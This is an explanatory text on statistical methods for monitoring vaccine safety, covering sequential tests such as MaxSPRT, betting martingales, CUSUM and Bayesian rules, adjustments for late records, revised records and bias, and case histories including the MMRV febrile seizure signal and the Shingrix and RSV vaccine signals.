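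Betting on a single relative risk has the same weakness as Wald's test, since the gambler may bet on the wrong one. A simple remedy is to split the dollar into four 25-cent bets, on relative risks of 1.5, 2, 3 and 5, and add up the winnings. The total is still a test martingale because a sum of fair bets is fair. The table shows both strategies applied to the seven weeks of Bell's palsy data used earlier to illustrate MaxSPRT.

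| Week | New cases | Wealth from betting on a relative risk of 2 | Wealth from the four bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1.21 | $1.04 |
| 2 | 2 | $2.94 | $2.73 |
| 3 | 0 | $1.79 | $1.26 |
| 4 | 3 | $8.66 | $7.86 |
| 5 | 0 | $5.25 | $3.53 |
| 6 | 2 | $12.75 | $9.28 |
| 7 | 2 | $30.92 | $25.73 |

Both pass $20 in week 7, when MaxSPRT also signaled. If they hadn't, the investigators could have kept monitoring for as long as they liked, or paused for a budget cut and resumed later.

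Testing repeatedly requires a somewhat higher threshold. When the expected count is 8, a single planned test needs 14 cases to raise an alarm, MaxSPRT with an upper limit of 20 needs 17, and the four bets need 18. At an expected count of 20, they need 29, 34 and 35. If the vaccine doubles the risk, each additional case takes another 25,000 vaccinated people on average. The four bets therefore need only slightly more cases than MaxSPRT over this range, and most of the increase over a single test comes from testing repeatedly. However, the four bets are poor at detecting small increases in risk. Even the bet on a relative risk of 1.5 tends to lose money when the true relative risk is below 1.23, and catching smaller risks would require splitting the dollar among more bets.

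In Zampieri's trials, the gambler bets on which treatment each patient received, and random assignment guarantees fair odds. Surveillance has no random assignment, so the odds can be wrong. If historical records understate the normal rate of Bell's palsy, the bets favor the gambler even when the vaccine is harmless, and Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of a false alarm.

### When the risk begins partway through

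MaxSPRT and the betting test both use all the data since the first dose. This works well if the risk has been there from the start, but it makes both tests slow to detect a risk that appears after years of safe use, such as when a manufacturer changes a production step or a batch is contaminated. After 40 ordinary weeks with 20 cases against an expected 20, the gambler betting on a doubled risk has a fifth of a cent left. Once a new risk appears, that money would have to grow more than 9,000-fold to produce a signal.

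The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero. Each week investigators calculate

new score = max(0, old score + c ln r − (r − 1)m),

where c and m are that week's observed and expected counts. This is Wald's score with a reset. Quiet weeks can't build up a debt that later cases have to repay, so the score always reflects the most suspicious recent stretch of data. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace the method to E. S. Page's work on industrial quality control.

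A CUSUM that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so a total type I error of 5% isn't possible. Investigators instead choose the average run length, which is the average number of looks before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Halme and Koivunen show that with a threshold of b, the average run length is at least e^b. A network that looks weekly and wants an average of at least ten years, or 520 looks, between false alarms can set b = ln 520 ≈ 6.25. With an average of ten years, the chance of a false alarm in any one year is still roughly 10%.

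Suppose the risk of Bell's palsy triples after 40 normal weeks, and the network runs a CUSUM with r = 3. The average count rises from 0.5 to 1.5 a week, so the score gains 1.5 × 1.10 − 1 = 0.65 a week and crosses 6.25 after about 10 weeks. With average counts, MaxSPRT with an upper limit of 50 would take 16 weeks. If the change came after 200 normal weeks, the CUSUM would still take about 10 weeks, but MaxSPRT with a limit of 200 would take 33, because it would count the excess together with the 100 ordinary cases from before the change.

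If the vaccine tripled the risk from the first dose, however, the CUSUM would again need about 10 weeks, while MaxSPRT with a limit of 20 would signal after 5 or 6 on average. MaxSPRT or a betting test is therefore a better choice for a new vaccine, and a CUSUM for a product that has already passed its first years safely. George Moustakides proved that if investigators know the rates before and after the change, no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay than the CUSUM. In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen, other methods were faster when the change came late.

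### A Bayesian rule

Li and colleagues propose giving up the fixed type I error. Their method starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each relative risk is before any data arrive, and updates it at every look. They use a gamma distribution, which is defined on positive numbers and makes the arithmetic easy. If the prior has shape a and rate b, the updated distribution after y observed cases against an expected μ is a gamma with shape a + y and rate b + μ. The program signals when the range containing the most plausible 95% of relative risks lies entirely above 1.

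The analysis of the 2010–2011 flu data used a prior with a = 2.618 and b = 1.618. In week 11, with 7 seizures observed and 2.54 expected, the mean of the updated distribution was 9.618/4.162 = 2.31. This is lower than the raw ratio of 2.75 because the prior pulls the estimate toward 1. The 95% range was 1.04 to 3.83, so the method signaled after 54,904 doses, two weeks before MaxSPRT.

Li and colleagues also compared the methods in simulations with ten looks. The table gives the results for an illness with about 140 expected cases in total and a fairly narrow prior.

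| Rule | False alarms when the vaccine is harmless | Missed when the relative risk is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxSPRT, with critical values for a test after every case | 0.8% | 62% |
| Bayesian, 95% range | 5.5% | 29% |
| Bayesian, 97.5% range | 3.0% | 39% |

The Bayesian rule missed far fewer small risks than MaxSPRT, but the comparison is unfair. Much of the difference arose because MaxSPRT's critical value of 4.0 was too high for ten looks, which left most of its permitted 5% false-alarm probability unused. By a rough calculation, a suitable critical value would be about 2.6, and MaxSPRT would then miss about 40% of the small risks.

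The rule doesn't guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate. In the simulations, the rate ranged from 5.5% to 11%, depending on the prior and how common the illness was. With unlimited looks at the data it would reach 100%, as it does for any fixed threshold for z. Li and colleagues accept this because they think a signal shouldn't end surveillance anyway, but they say the method may not suit trials that need a strict false positive rate.

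Bayesian methods can offer a different guarantee about false alarms. Halme and Koivunen describe a test by Albert Shiryaev that signals when the probability that a change has already happened reaches 95%. If the prior is correct, at most 5% of runs end in a false alarm. The rule of Li and colleagues doesn't have this guarantee, because a gamma prior gives zero probability to a relative risk of exactly 1, the value for a harmless vaccine. They describe their prior as favoring no added risk because it peaks at 1, but the prior they used for the flu data puts 69% of its probability on relative risks above 1. A program that adopts the rule has to run simulations with its own schedule, prior and background rate to find out how often a harmless vaccine would cause an alarm.

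## Handling late records, revised records and bias

Every threshold described so far assumes that the network has counted all cases to date, that those counts will not change, and that a harmless vaccine would produce the expected number. Health data often violate all three assumptions because records arrive late, doctors and auditors correct them after a test has used them, and the expected count may come from people who differ from those vaccinated.

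### Late records

Leite and colleagues identify three sources of delay in British general practice records. A doctor may take time to reach a diagnosis, a hospital that makes the diagnosis must write to the practice, and researchers receive the data only once a month. Leite and colleagues assumed no delay in recording vaccinations, which the practices themselves gave. The number of people vaccinated is therefore up to date while the number of cases lags, which makes a vaccine look safer than it is.

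The Bell's palsy network runs a single test after 200,000 people, with 4 expected cases and a threshold of 9. If the vaccine triples the risk, the test has 84% power. If only three-quarters of the cases have reached the database by then, the average count falls from 12 to 9 and the power falls to 54%. The type I error also falls, from 2.1% to 0.4%, so the test is much stricter than the network intended.

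Real delays depend heavily on the illness. Leite, Andrews and Thomas (2017), in *Timeliness of recording in the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD)*, measured them for four conditions. The last two columns cover patients who also had a hospital diagnosis, with delays measured from the date of that diagnosis.

| Condition | Recorded within 1 month | Recorded within 6 months | Hospital patients, within 1 month | Hospital patients, within 6 months |
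|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell's palsy | 89% | 94% | 84% | 93% |
| Seizures | 83% | 95% | 70% | 87% |
| Optic neuritis | 72% | 92% | 67% | 90% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | 68% | 88% | 50% | 85% |

These are shares of the records that eventually arrive, but some records never arrive. Of 1,680 patients with a hospital diagnosis of Guillain-Barré syndrome, only 356 also had the diagnosis in their general practice records. If that share stays constant, the past rate and the current count are too low by the same proportion, so the missing cases reduce the test's power without biasing it.

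Insurance claims can be slower. Jeong and colleagues report that a claim in Korea takes about three months to become available, and sometimes more than six, because the insurer reviews and pays it first.

The simplest remedy is to wait for the late records. After a month the network would have 89% of its Bell's palsy records, but at 25,000 people a week it would have vaccinated another 100,000. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, even a six-month wait leaves 12% of the records missing, and the flu seasons that Leite and colleagues monitored lasted only seven months.

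New York City's health department compromises between speed and completeness when it searches for disease outbreaks. It tests each four-week period on the following Monday, then again on the next four Mondays as more reports arrive. *Refining Historical Limits Method to Improve Disease Cluster Detection, New York City* gives a median delay of 5 days, with medians for individual diseases between 0 and 24 days. Each repeat test is another look at the data, and a program with a fixed type I error would have to allow for it.

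Investigators can instead test at once and scale down the expected count to match the incomplete data:

expected count = Σ (person-time in the risk window × past rate × share of records that have arrived).

Leite and colleagues measured the time from the middle of each person's risk window to the practice's last data collection. They looked up what share of past cases had reached the records within that time. If the time was 30 days and 75% of past cases had arrived within 30 days, they counted 75% of that person's follow-up.

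In the Bell's palsy example, scaling reduces the expected count from 4 to 3. The average of 9 recorded cases then gives the correct relative risk of 3. The network can lower its threshold to 8, which gives a type I error of 1.2% and a power of 68%. The power is still below 84%, mainly because a quarter of the cases are missing, but the network can test again the following week. Scaling usually seems better than waiting, since a large risk may be visible in the first cases to arrive.

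False signals can occur if records start to arrive faster than they used to. If analysts assume that 60% of records have arrived when 75% have, they will expect 2.4 cases instead of 3, and a harmless vaccine will appear to raise the risk by 25%. Jeong and colleagues compared delays in 2019 with those in early 2020 and used the faster pattern, which keeps false signals rare by keeping the expected count high. That precaution wouldn't help if a safety scare led doctors to record the suspected illness more promptly.

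In a self-controlled design, late records can make a vaccine look dangerous. The comparison window usually comes after the risk window, so its records are less complete. Suppose the windows are equally long, and the database has 90% of the cases from the risk window but only 60% from the comparison window. If the vaccine were harmless, 60% of the recorded cases would still fall in the risk window, and the vaccine would appear to raise the risk by half. Leite and colleagues scaled each window by its completeness and used the resulting ratio of comparison window to risk window in the binomial test. In this example the ratio would be 0.67 instead of 1.

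A late record may also have the wrong date. Parents often take a child with a seizure to an emergency department, and the family doctor may record the seizure days later. Leite and colleagues therefore extended their risk window for febrile seizures after the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine from days 6–11 to days 6–21, which could dilute any real increase.

### Revised records

Silva and Maro use a very small self-controlled study to show how much a correction to the records can matter. Its comparison window is twice as long as its risk window, so if the vaccine is harmless, each case has a one-in-three chance of falling in the risk window. The plan has two tests and a total type I error of 5%, of which the first test may use up to 2.5%.

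By the first test there have been four cases. The chance that all four fall in the risk window is (1/3)^4, or 1.2%, so four out of four is a signal. The chance of three or more is

4 × (1/3)^3 × (2/3) + (1/3)^4 = 11.1%,

so three out of four is not. Now suppose all four cases are in the risk window and the network signals. A later correction then moves one of them into the comparison window. The signal now rests on a result that a harmless vaccine would produce 11.1% of the time, more than double the error the plan allowed for both tests together.

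Some programs freeze the data used in each test, even if they later learn that it was wrong. Others restart the alpha-spending plan as though they had spent no alpha. Silva and Maro consider neither satisfactory. Freezing the data keeps the false cases in the count, and restarting gives the program a new chance of a false alarm each time.

Their alternative is robust alpha spending. Before monitoring begins, investigators state the largest net number of cases that they think the records could wrongly place in the exposed group or the risk window. They then set each threshold high enough to keep the type I error within the plan even if that many cases are misplaced. In the simplest version, the threshold rises by that number. With an allowance of one, the small study could not signal at its first test, because it would need five cases out of four. If three more cases arrived before the second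 test, it would need six out of seven instead of five. The investigators also extend the maximum length of monitoring to keep the planned power.

Silva and Maro tested the method by simulation, with risk and comparison groups of equal size and between one and ten new cases at each test. They planned for a type I error of 5% and at least 90% power to detect a doubled risk. The last column counts cases in both groups.

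| Net cases wrongly counted as exposed | Allowance | Type I error | Power, relative risk 2 | Average cases at a signal, relative risk 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.1% | 96.8% | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 18.2% | 99.4% | 34.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.1% | 97.6% | 64.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.2% | 92.7% | 78.1 |

Three misplaced cases more than tripled the type I error, and the right allowance brought it back below 5%. The average wait rose from about 35 cases to 65, but that comparison overstates the delay from the allowance, since the test without one was fast partly because it counted false evidence. With perfect records and no allowance, the average wait was 53 cases, about 12 fewer than with the allowance. An allowance of three that proved unnecessary added 25 cases to the wait.

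When investigators compare cases with a historical rate, only false cases (those wrongly added to the count) can inflate the type I error. Investigators can add missed cases to the next test without harm. In the Poisson simulation, three false cases raised the error to 17.0%, and allowing for three reduced it to 4.7%. An unnecessary allowance of three lengthened the average wait by 46%, almost the same proportion as in the binomial simulation.

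Silva and Maro also applied the method to real data on a known harm. The research team had extracted the data twice, several months apart. The first extraction had 16 cases in the treatment group and 4 in the comparison group, just enough for a signal. In the second, one of the comparison cases was gone, which strengthened the evidence against the product. The ordinary test signaled with either version. With an allowance of one, the threshold was 17, so the first test did not signal. The error that the allowance guards against had not occurred, so using it would only have delayed a correct signal.

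To choose the size of the allowance, Silva and Maro suggest extracting the same set of records at every update and counting how many change. They think an allowance of two is enough when about 10% of cases are in the wrong group, and illustrate this with a simulated run of 120 cases. By the end, five cases were wrongly in the exposed group and four were wrongly outside it, a net error of one. The errors nearly canceled because the simulation made both kinds equally likely. A program that tests diagnosis codes first and reviews the charts later could lose many more cases than it gains. In the Guillain-Barré study by Hanson and colleagues, reviewers rejected 53 of 100 cases.

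For rare illnesses, waiting for even a few extra cases to allow for corrections can delay a signal considerably. If a vaccine doubles the risk of Bell's palsy, two extra cases require at least another 50,000 vaccinated people. But signals based on very few cases are the most vulnerable to a correction. Jeong and colleagues found a signal for anaphylaxis among Koreans aged 18 to 39 from two cases, the minimum they allowed, and one correction would have canceled it. The signal held up, and the count eventually reached 133, about 17 times the expected number.

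### Measuring bias with negative controls

A comparison can be biased even when the records are complete and final. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie et al., 2023) illustrates this with a simulated product that has no effect. A hidden trait, such as frailty, makes people slightly more likely both to receive the product and to fall ill. Someone one standard deviation above average for this trait has a 40% chance of exposure instead of 30%, and a 4% chance of illness instead of 3%. These figures imply an apparent relative risk of about 1.17. As the sample grows, the confidence interval narrows around that wrong value until it excludes 1 and the false signal looks certain. Alpha spending can't prevent this because it controls only errors due to chance.

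Schuemie and colleagues estimate the bias using negative controls, events that the vaccine is believed not to affect. For the 2009 H1N1 flu vaccine they chose 93, including bruised toes and hepatitis C. A computer first listed conditions about as common as suspected vaccine harms and about as likely to involve a hospital stay, and clinicians then reviewed the list. The true relative risk for each control should be 1. If the estimates vary around 1 by more than chance explains, or are mostly above it, the study design is biased.

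The method, called empirical calibration, fits a normal distribution to the biases on a logarithmic scale, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then judges the event under study against that distribution instead of against zero bias. If b is the logarithm of the estimated relative risk and s is its standard error, the calibrated score is

z = (b − μ)/√(σ² + s²).

Suppose μ and σ are both 0.2, so the design typically inflates relative risks by 22%, but the amount varies by event. A study estimates a relative risk of 1.8, with s = 0.2. The ordinary score is 0.588/0.2 = 2.94, which looks like strong evidence. The calibrated score is 0.388/0.283 = 1.37, below the 1.645 needed for a one-sided 5% test.

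To calibrate MaxSPRT, Schuemie and colleagues add bias to the simulation that sets its critical value. At each simulated look, they draw a bias at random from the fitted distribution, multiply the expected number of new cases by it, and then draw the observed number. They refit the distribution as data accumulate, so the critical value changes from look to look.

They tried this on H1N1 vaccinations in US electronic health records, with nine monthly looks. They treated each negative control in turn as the event under study and used the others to estimate bias. The table gives the share of the 93 controls that produced a false signal.

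| Correction | Historical comparator | Self-controlled design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| MaxSPRT and calibration | 5.4% | 4.3% |

With the historical comparator, 26 of the 93 harmless events produced signals without correction. MaxSPRT alone eliminated 9, calibration alone 16, and the two together 21. Bias was therefore a bigger problem than repeated looks, even though the comparison already adjusted for age and sex. The self-controlled design had little bias to correct, and its percentages differ by only a few events. Schuemie and colleagues say they could not have known this about either design without the negative controls. Investigators could also use negative controls to choose a design before monitoring begins.

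Calibration also makes real harms harder to detect. The H1N1 study couldn't measure this loss because it included only harmless events. In the simulations, calibration often increased the share of harms missed when bias was present, but made little difference when there was none. The loss can be permanent because more data reduce s but not σ. If μ and σ are both 0.2 and the event has the typical bias, the true relative risk has to exceed e^(1.645 × 0.2), or 1.39, to produce a signal even with unlimited data. To detect smaller risks, a program needs a design with less variable bias.

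(Schuemie works for Janssen, a vaccine maker with an interest in fewer false signals. The FDA funded the study, and the software is public.)

### Bayesian bias correction

Bu, Schuemie and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Surveillance with Adaptive Bias Correction*, build the same idea into a Bayesian rule. They start with even odds that the vaccine raises the risk, unlike Li and colleagues, whose prior for the flu data favored an increase. At each look, the computer does the following:

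1. It estimates the distribution of bias from the negative controls.
2. It calculates which relative risks are plausible for the event under study, given the data and the prior.
3. It draws a value from each distribution, on the logarithmic scale, and subtracts the bias.
4. It repeats the draw many times and counts how often the corrected value is above zero, meaning an increased risk.

The program signals if that share exceeds a chosen level, such as 95%. In the example above, with an estimated relative risk of 1.8, the share would be about 91%, so there would be no signal. Without the correction it would be 99.8%. The rule doesn't need a planned number of looks, so investigators can continue for as long as data arrive.

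Bu and colleagues tested the method on records of more than 360 million US patients, using past flu, shingles and human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccinations and 93 negative controls. In one insurance database, they compared illness after the HPV vaccine with historical rates unadjusted for age or sex. MaxSPRT signaled for more than half of the negative controls, while the Bayesian rule signaled for about 5%. In a separate simulation without bias, continuing MaxSPRT for 24 looks with a threshold meant for 12 raised the type I error to only 6.6%. Among harmless events across 3,352 analyses, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true relative risk 68% of the time on average, compared with 95% for the corrected intervals.

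To measure power, Bu and colleagues created artificial harms by shifting the negative controls' results upward, as if the vaccine had multiplied the risk by 1.5, 2 or 4. They set thresholds that gave both methods about the same type I error. In the HPV data, the Bayesian rule then usually detected more of these harms and detected them sooner, especially the smaller ones.

However, Bu and colleagues compared their Bayesian rule with ordinary MaxSPRT, not the calibrated version. The results are good evidence for correcting bias, but they don't show that a Bayesian rule is the best way to do it. The error near 5% was measured over at most 12 monthly looks, and Bu and colleagues leave long-run error control to future work. They also fed the records in by date, so the test didn't include late or revised data.

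The correction also cannot make up for a shortage of cases. One database had only six cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after the shingles vaccine Shingrix, so the corrected relative risk of 2.82 had a 95% interval of 0.43 to 19.

### Do negative controls share the bias?

Both methods assume that the bias for the event under study comes from the same distribution as the biases for the negative controls. Schuemie and colleagues admit that this is a "leap of faith", but argue that assuming no bias at all is a bigger one. They cite tests in which each control's bias could be predicted from the others. Those tests show that the negative controls resemble one another, but not that a suspected harm resembles them. The artificial harms of Bu and colleagues have the same limitation because their bias comes from the negative controls.

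The assumption is most plausible for faults that affect many diagnoses at once. In the 2003 pilot that Davis describes, the seizure rate rose, probably because data collection improved. That improvement would probably have raised the rates of other diagnoses too, so a set of negative controls could have revealed the trend.

Unrelated negative controls can't detect bias from publicity about one side effect. Jeong and colleagues used colonic diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall, as their negative control for COVID-19 vaccines. It produced no signal, which is some reassurance about the expected rates in general. But the foreign reports that may have made Korean doctors quicker to diagnose myocarditis gave them no reason to look for diverticulitis, and adding 92 more unrelated illnesses as controls wouldn't have revealed any such bias.

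With the earlier values of μ and σ, the correction can fail in either direction. If publicity doubled the recorded rate of a harmless event, its calibrated score would approach (0.693 − 0.2)/0.2 = 2.5 as data accumulated, and the program would raise a false alarm. If a vaccine raised the risk of an event by half and the comparison for that event was unbiased, the score would approach only 1.0, and the program would never detect the harm.

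Trang, Bazelier and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs*, recommend choosing each negative control to match a particular suspected bias. The right choice depends on the study design. One Welsh study compared different periods in the same people and used hip fractures to check whether pandemic disruption of health care had distorted the comparison. Hip fractures would not reveal that disruption in a comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people on the same date, because the disruption would affect both groups equally.

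*Multiply Robust Causal Inference with Double Negative Control Adjustment* (2018) addresses one possible source of bias in evaluating the combined DTaP-IPV-Hib vaccine that Nelson and colleagues monitored. Some parents are quicker to take a child to the doctor, which could affect both the choice of vaccine and the chance of a fever diagnosis. The analysis used injuries as a negative control outcome and ringworm as a negative control exposure, since both should reflect parents' readiness to seek care.

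A targeted control is more convincing than an untargeted one, such as a bruised toe, if the investigators have identified the right bias. Schuemie and colleagues use a large, varied set of controls because they doubt that anyone can identify every bias in advance. Investigators can combine the two approaches, using the large set to test the design as a whole and a few targeted controls to test specific suspicions. Even then, a reassuring result doesn't prove that the design is free of bias. Trang and colleagues warn that two biases can cancel out, that a control may have too few cases to reveal a bias, and that the size of the bias in a control does not by itself give its size in the event under study.

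The best control for bias from publicity may be the suspected event at a time when the vaccine could not plausibly have caused it. Trang and colleagues give the example of febrile seizures 8 to 14 days after a flu vaccination. Parents may still be watching the child closely, so an excess of seizures then would suggest that vigilance is increasing the count. The method requires a known risk window, and it could miss this bias if vigilance fades within a week.

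Jeong and colleagues recommend checking suspected cases against medical records or laboratory results. This would remove cases that doctors had mislabeled as myocarditis, but not mild, genuine cases that they would have missed before the publicity. Trang and colleagues think these mild cases probably added to the count after the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine.

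## Investigating a signal: the record of vaccine monitoring

After a signal, investigators must find out whether the extra cases are genuine, whether they began after vaccination, and whether anything other than the vaccine could explain them. The sequential test can't settle these questions. Lieu and colleagues acknowledged that MaxSPRT is not designed to definitively establish cause. Before their study of the Menactra vaccine had produced any signal, they listed the checks they would make if one appeared with a relative risk of at least 2.

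### The steps after a signal

The quickest check is to look for problems in the data. Every health plan gives the same vaccine, so if one plan accounts for most of the excess adverse events, a change in that plan's coding may be a more likely explanation than harm from the vaccine. Lieu and colleagues therefore planned to analyze each plan separately.

Investigators also look at when the cases began. Many vaccine harms appear after a characteristic delay, while unrelated illnesses should be spread fairly evenly over the following weeks. Suppose 20 seizures occur within 42 days of vaccination and 6 of them fall on days 7 to 10. If the four-day stretch was chosen beforehand, six or more would fall in it by chance 0.9% of the time. But 42 days contain 39 overlapping four-day stretches, so a search of all of them will find such a cluster by chance more often. The Datalink corrects for the search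 with the temporal scan statistic. A computer scatters the 20 seizures at random over the 42 days thousands of times and finds the most striking cluster each time. The analyst then counts how often these clusters are as striking as the real one.

Reading the medical charts takes longer. Klein (2023), in *Rapid Generation of Vaccine Safety Evidence During COVID-19*, describes how the Datalink sped this up during the pandemic. Staff first reviewed new cases, usually within a week, to check that the illness was new and had started after vaccination. They dropped the cases that failed this check, so case counts could fall from one week to the next. They kept the rest in the weekly tests until the records were complete enough for a full review.

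Investigators then try a different comparator, because a fault in historical rates usually won't affect a comparison with other people over the same dates. A fuller study can also adjust for more differences between the groups and add new data. The cases that caused a signal include any chance excess, so a follow-up study that reuses them will partly reproduce that excess.

For the same reason, the estimated relative risk at the time of a signal is usually too high. In the Bell's palsy network from earlier sections, a signal requires at least 7 cases when 2 are expected, so any signal at that point gives an estimate of 3.5 or more, even if the true relative risk is 1.5. In a study of COVID-19 vaccines in Korea, Jeong and colleagues found 21 signals for different combinations of illness, age group, vaccine type and dose. In 16 of them, the estimate had fallen by the end of the study.

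### Who decides

In the United States, the people who run the tests are separate from those who decide what to do about the vaccine. The CDC's Immunization Safety Office, working with the Datalink, detects and evaluates signals. According to the National Academies, a group of experts known as VaST independently reviewed the findings during the pandemic and presented them to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). ACIP advises the CDC on who should receive each vaccine. The FDA decides whether a vaccine's label needs a warning.

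Detecting a possible harm and deciding whether to change vaccination policy need different standards of evidence. A test designed to catch harms early will sometimes raise false alarms, and changing policy after every alarm would itself do harm. The decision also depends on facts that the test leaves out, such as how serious the side effect is, how much disease the vaccine prevents and whether there is a safer alternative.

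### A confirmed harm: febrile seizures after the MMRV vaccine

In 2005 the FDA licensed MMRV, a single injection against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox). Children had previously needed separate MMR and varicella injections. ACIP at first preferred the combined vaccine. *Connecting the data to the science* (Nelson, 2016) describes what happened next.

Trials had already shown that one-year-olds had more fever and rash 5 to 12 days after MMRV than after the two separate injections. Researchers also knew that MMR causes about one additional febrile seizure for every 3,000 to 4,000 doses, but they didn't know whether the extra fevers after MMRV would lead to extra seizures.

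From 2006 to 2008 the Datalink monitored MMRV in children aged 12 to 23 months. Each week it compared the number of seizures in the 42 days after vaccination with the number expected from past MMR recipients, using the Poisson version of MaxSPRT. The signal came after 43,353 doses. The seizures clustered on days 7 to 10, when the trials had found extra fevers.

The follow-up study compared 83,107 doses of MMRV with 376,354 pairs of separate injections, adjusting for age, health plan, year and respiratory virus season. Febrile seizures on days 7 to 10 were 1.98 times as common after MMRV (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). Adjusting for the share of cases confirmed by chart review changed the ratio slightly, to 2.04. MMRV caused 4.3 more seizures per 10,000 doses than the separate injections, or about one more per 2,300 doses. At that rate, the doses given before the signal caused about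 19 additional seizures. Interim data from a separate study sponsored by Merck, the manufacturer, supported the result.

ACIP dropped its preference for MMRV in February 2008 and asked a work group to study the question. In June 2009 it recommended separate injections for the first dose, unless parents still preferred MMRV after hearing the benefits and risks of both options. It preferred MMRV for the second dose. Besides the seizure data, the committee considered how a febrile seizure affects the child's health and the family, what parents thought of extra injections, and how clinics would carry out the policy.

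Other experts drew a different policy conclusion from the same risk estimate. *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases in low- to middle-income countries* cites the 4.3 extra seizures per 10,000 doses, then reports an expert panel's view that the benefits of MMRV greatly outweigh the risks and that young children should receive it as their first dose.

The statistical method affected how quickly the test found this harm. Nelson also describes tests on data from four Sentinel sites, where the comparators were children who received the separate injections during the same period. A test based on the difference in risk signaled after 17,321 doses, and one based on logistic regression after 48,233. The gap of about 31,000 doses corresponds to 13 extra seizures. Nelson argues that risk differences are more stable than ratios when events are rare, and that they find harms faster, but one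 known harm is weak evidence for a general rule. The faster test gave a relative risk of 2.86 when it signaled, well above the follow-up study's 1.98.

### How many early signals were real

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed three years of monitoring at the Datalink, covering five vaccines with five to seven outcomes each. Monitoring in this early period produced ten signals, and the investigators concluded that nine were spurious. The other, evidently the MMRV signal, led to a change in national policy.

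Five vaccines with five to seven outcomes each make 25 to 35 combinations. If each combination had a 5% chance of a false signal, there would be one or two false signals on average. That number would be somewhat higher if the team tested some outcomes against more than one comparator, but chance is still unlikely to explain most of the nine signals. Yih and colleagues also blame imprecise background rates, changes in true incidence or in coding, other confounding, unsuitable comparison groups and miscoded diagnoses. They had corrected some of these problems by 2011 and thought that others would affect any surveillance system.

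This agrees with the H1N1 study by Schuemie and colleagues in the previous section, in which bias caused more false signals than repeated looks did. A stricter threshold would have stopped some of the nine, but it would also have delayed the MMRV signal. Better estimates of background rates could have reduced false alarms without that delay.

The Datalink reported only the confirmed signal to outside bodies at the time. This spared the public nine false alarms, but outsiders couldn't check the investigators' reasons for dismissing them.

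### A faded signal and a small risk

A signal can fade even when the vaccine does carry a risk, as happened with Shingrix, a shingles vaccine that the FDA licensed in 2017. In *Active Postlicensure Safety Surveillance for Recombinant Zoster Vaccine*, Nelson, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues (2023) monitored 647,833 doses in people aged 50 and over during 2018 and 2019. Each month they tested ten outcomes against the rates among past recipients of Zostavax, an older shingles vaccine. They did not correct for testing ten outcomes, so as not to miss a harm. They left each person out of the tests until 12 weeks after vaccination so that late records could arrive.

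The second monthly test produced a signal for Guillain-Barré syndrome, with 3 cases against about 0.6 expected and a relative risk of 5.25. The fifth produced a signal for Bell's palsy, with 36 cases against 24 expected. The team then stopped the formal tests for these two outcomes but kept counting cases. By the end there were 86 cases of Bell's palsy against 96 expected. There were 6 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome against 4.8 expected, and its relative risk had fallen to 1.24.

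A physician then reviewed the charts. Three of the six people with Guillain-Barré syndrome after Shingrix had symptoms before they were vaccinated. Of the five cases after Zostavax, the review confirmed two and rejected two, and the chart for the fifth was unavailable. The relative risk was 1.56 if the fifth was not a true case and 1.04 if it was. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure ran from 0.18 to 18.62, so the data were consistent with both a large decrease and a large increase in risk.

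The original signal was also weaker than it looked, because the historical rate came from only those five Zostavax cases. If that rate were exact, a single test would show three or more cases by chance about 2% of the time. Allowing for the uncertainty in the rate raises this to about 4%.

Nelson (2020), in *Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) update on post-licensure safety monitoring*, told ACIP that the Datalink had insufficient evidence to determine whether Shingrix increased the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. A much larger study of Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, covered 3.7 million doses and found a higher risk in the first 42 days after vaccination than in days 43 to 183. *Prevention of Herpes Zoster* reports 3.1 extra cases per million doses (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.6), and *Off-Target Effects of Recombinant Zoster Vaccine* reports a relative risk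 of 2.84. According to *Herpes Zoster Vaccines*, the FDA found an association but not enough evidence to establish cause, and the manufacturer added a warning to the label.

If the Medicare estimate is right, Shingrix caused about two extra cases among the Datalink's 648,000 doses. The final count of 6 cases, against 4.8 expected, fits that risk about as well as it fits no added risk. The later data showed that the fivefold estimate was too high but could not rule out a smaller increase in risk.

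### Old cases counted as new

Chart review had a larger effect on a signal for vaccines against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes serious lung infections in older people. Donahue's *Rapid Cycle Analysis of Respiratory Syncytial Virus Vaccines in Older Adults* covers about 366,000 doses monitored by April 2024, 88% of them GSK's vaccine.

The first test, in March 2024, signaled for immune thrombocytopenia, in which the immune system destroys the blood cells that help clotting. Among people who received GSK's vaccine and no other vaccine that day, 19 had the diagnosis in days 1 to 21 after vaccination, compared with 6.3 expected from the rate in days 22 to 42. The p-value was 0.012, just below the threshold of 0.014. The primary comparison, with days 43 to 63, did not signal, with an expected count of 8.1 and a p-value of 0.040.

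A quick review of the 19 charts found that 15 of the cases either were not new or had begun before vaccination. The remaining 4 were fewer than the 6.3 expected, but the expected count still came from unreviewed diagnosis codes. If the reviewers rejected the same share of comparison cases, the expected count would fall to about 1.3 and the relative risk would again be about 3, though based on only 4 cases. Review of the comparison cases was still under way in April 2024.

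### Monitoring COVID-19 vaccines

The Vaccine Safety Datalink monitored 23 serious outcomes after COVID-19 vaccination. Its interim results for the mRNA vaccines, published in September 2021, covered 11.8 million doses. Klein reports no signals in the whole population aged 12 and over. A separate analysis of people aged 12 to 39 found more myocarditis and pericarditis (inflammation of the membrane around the heart), especially in the first week after vaccination.

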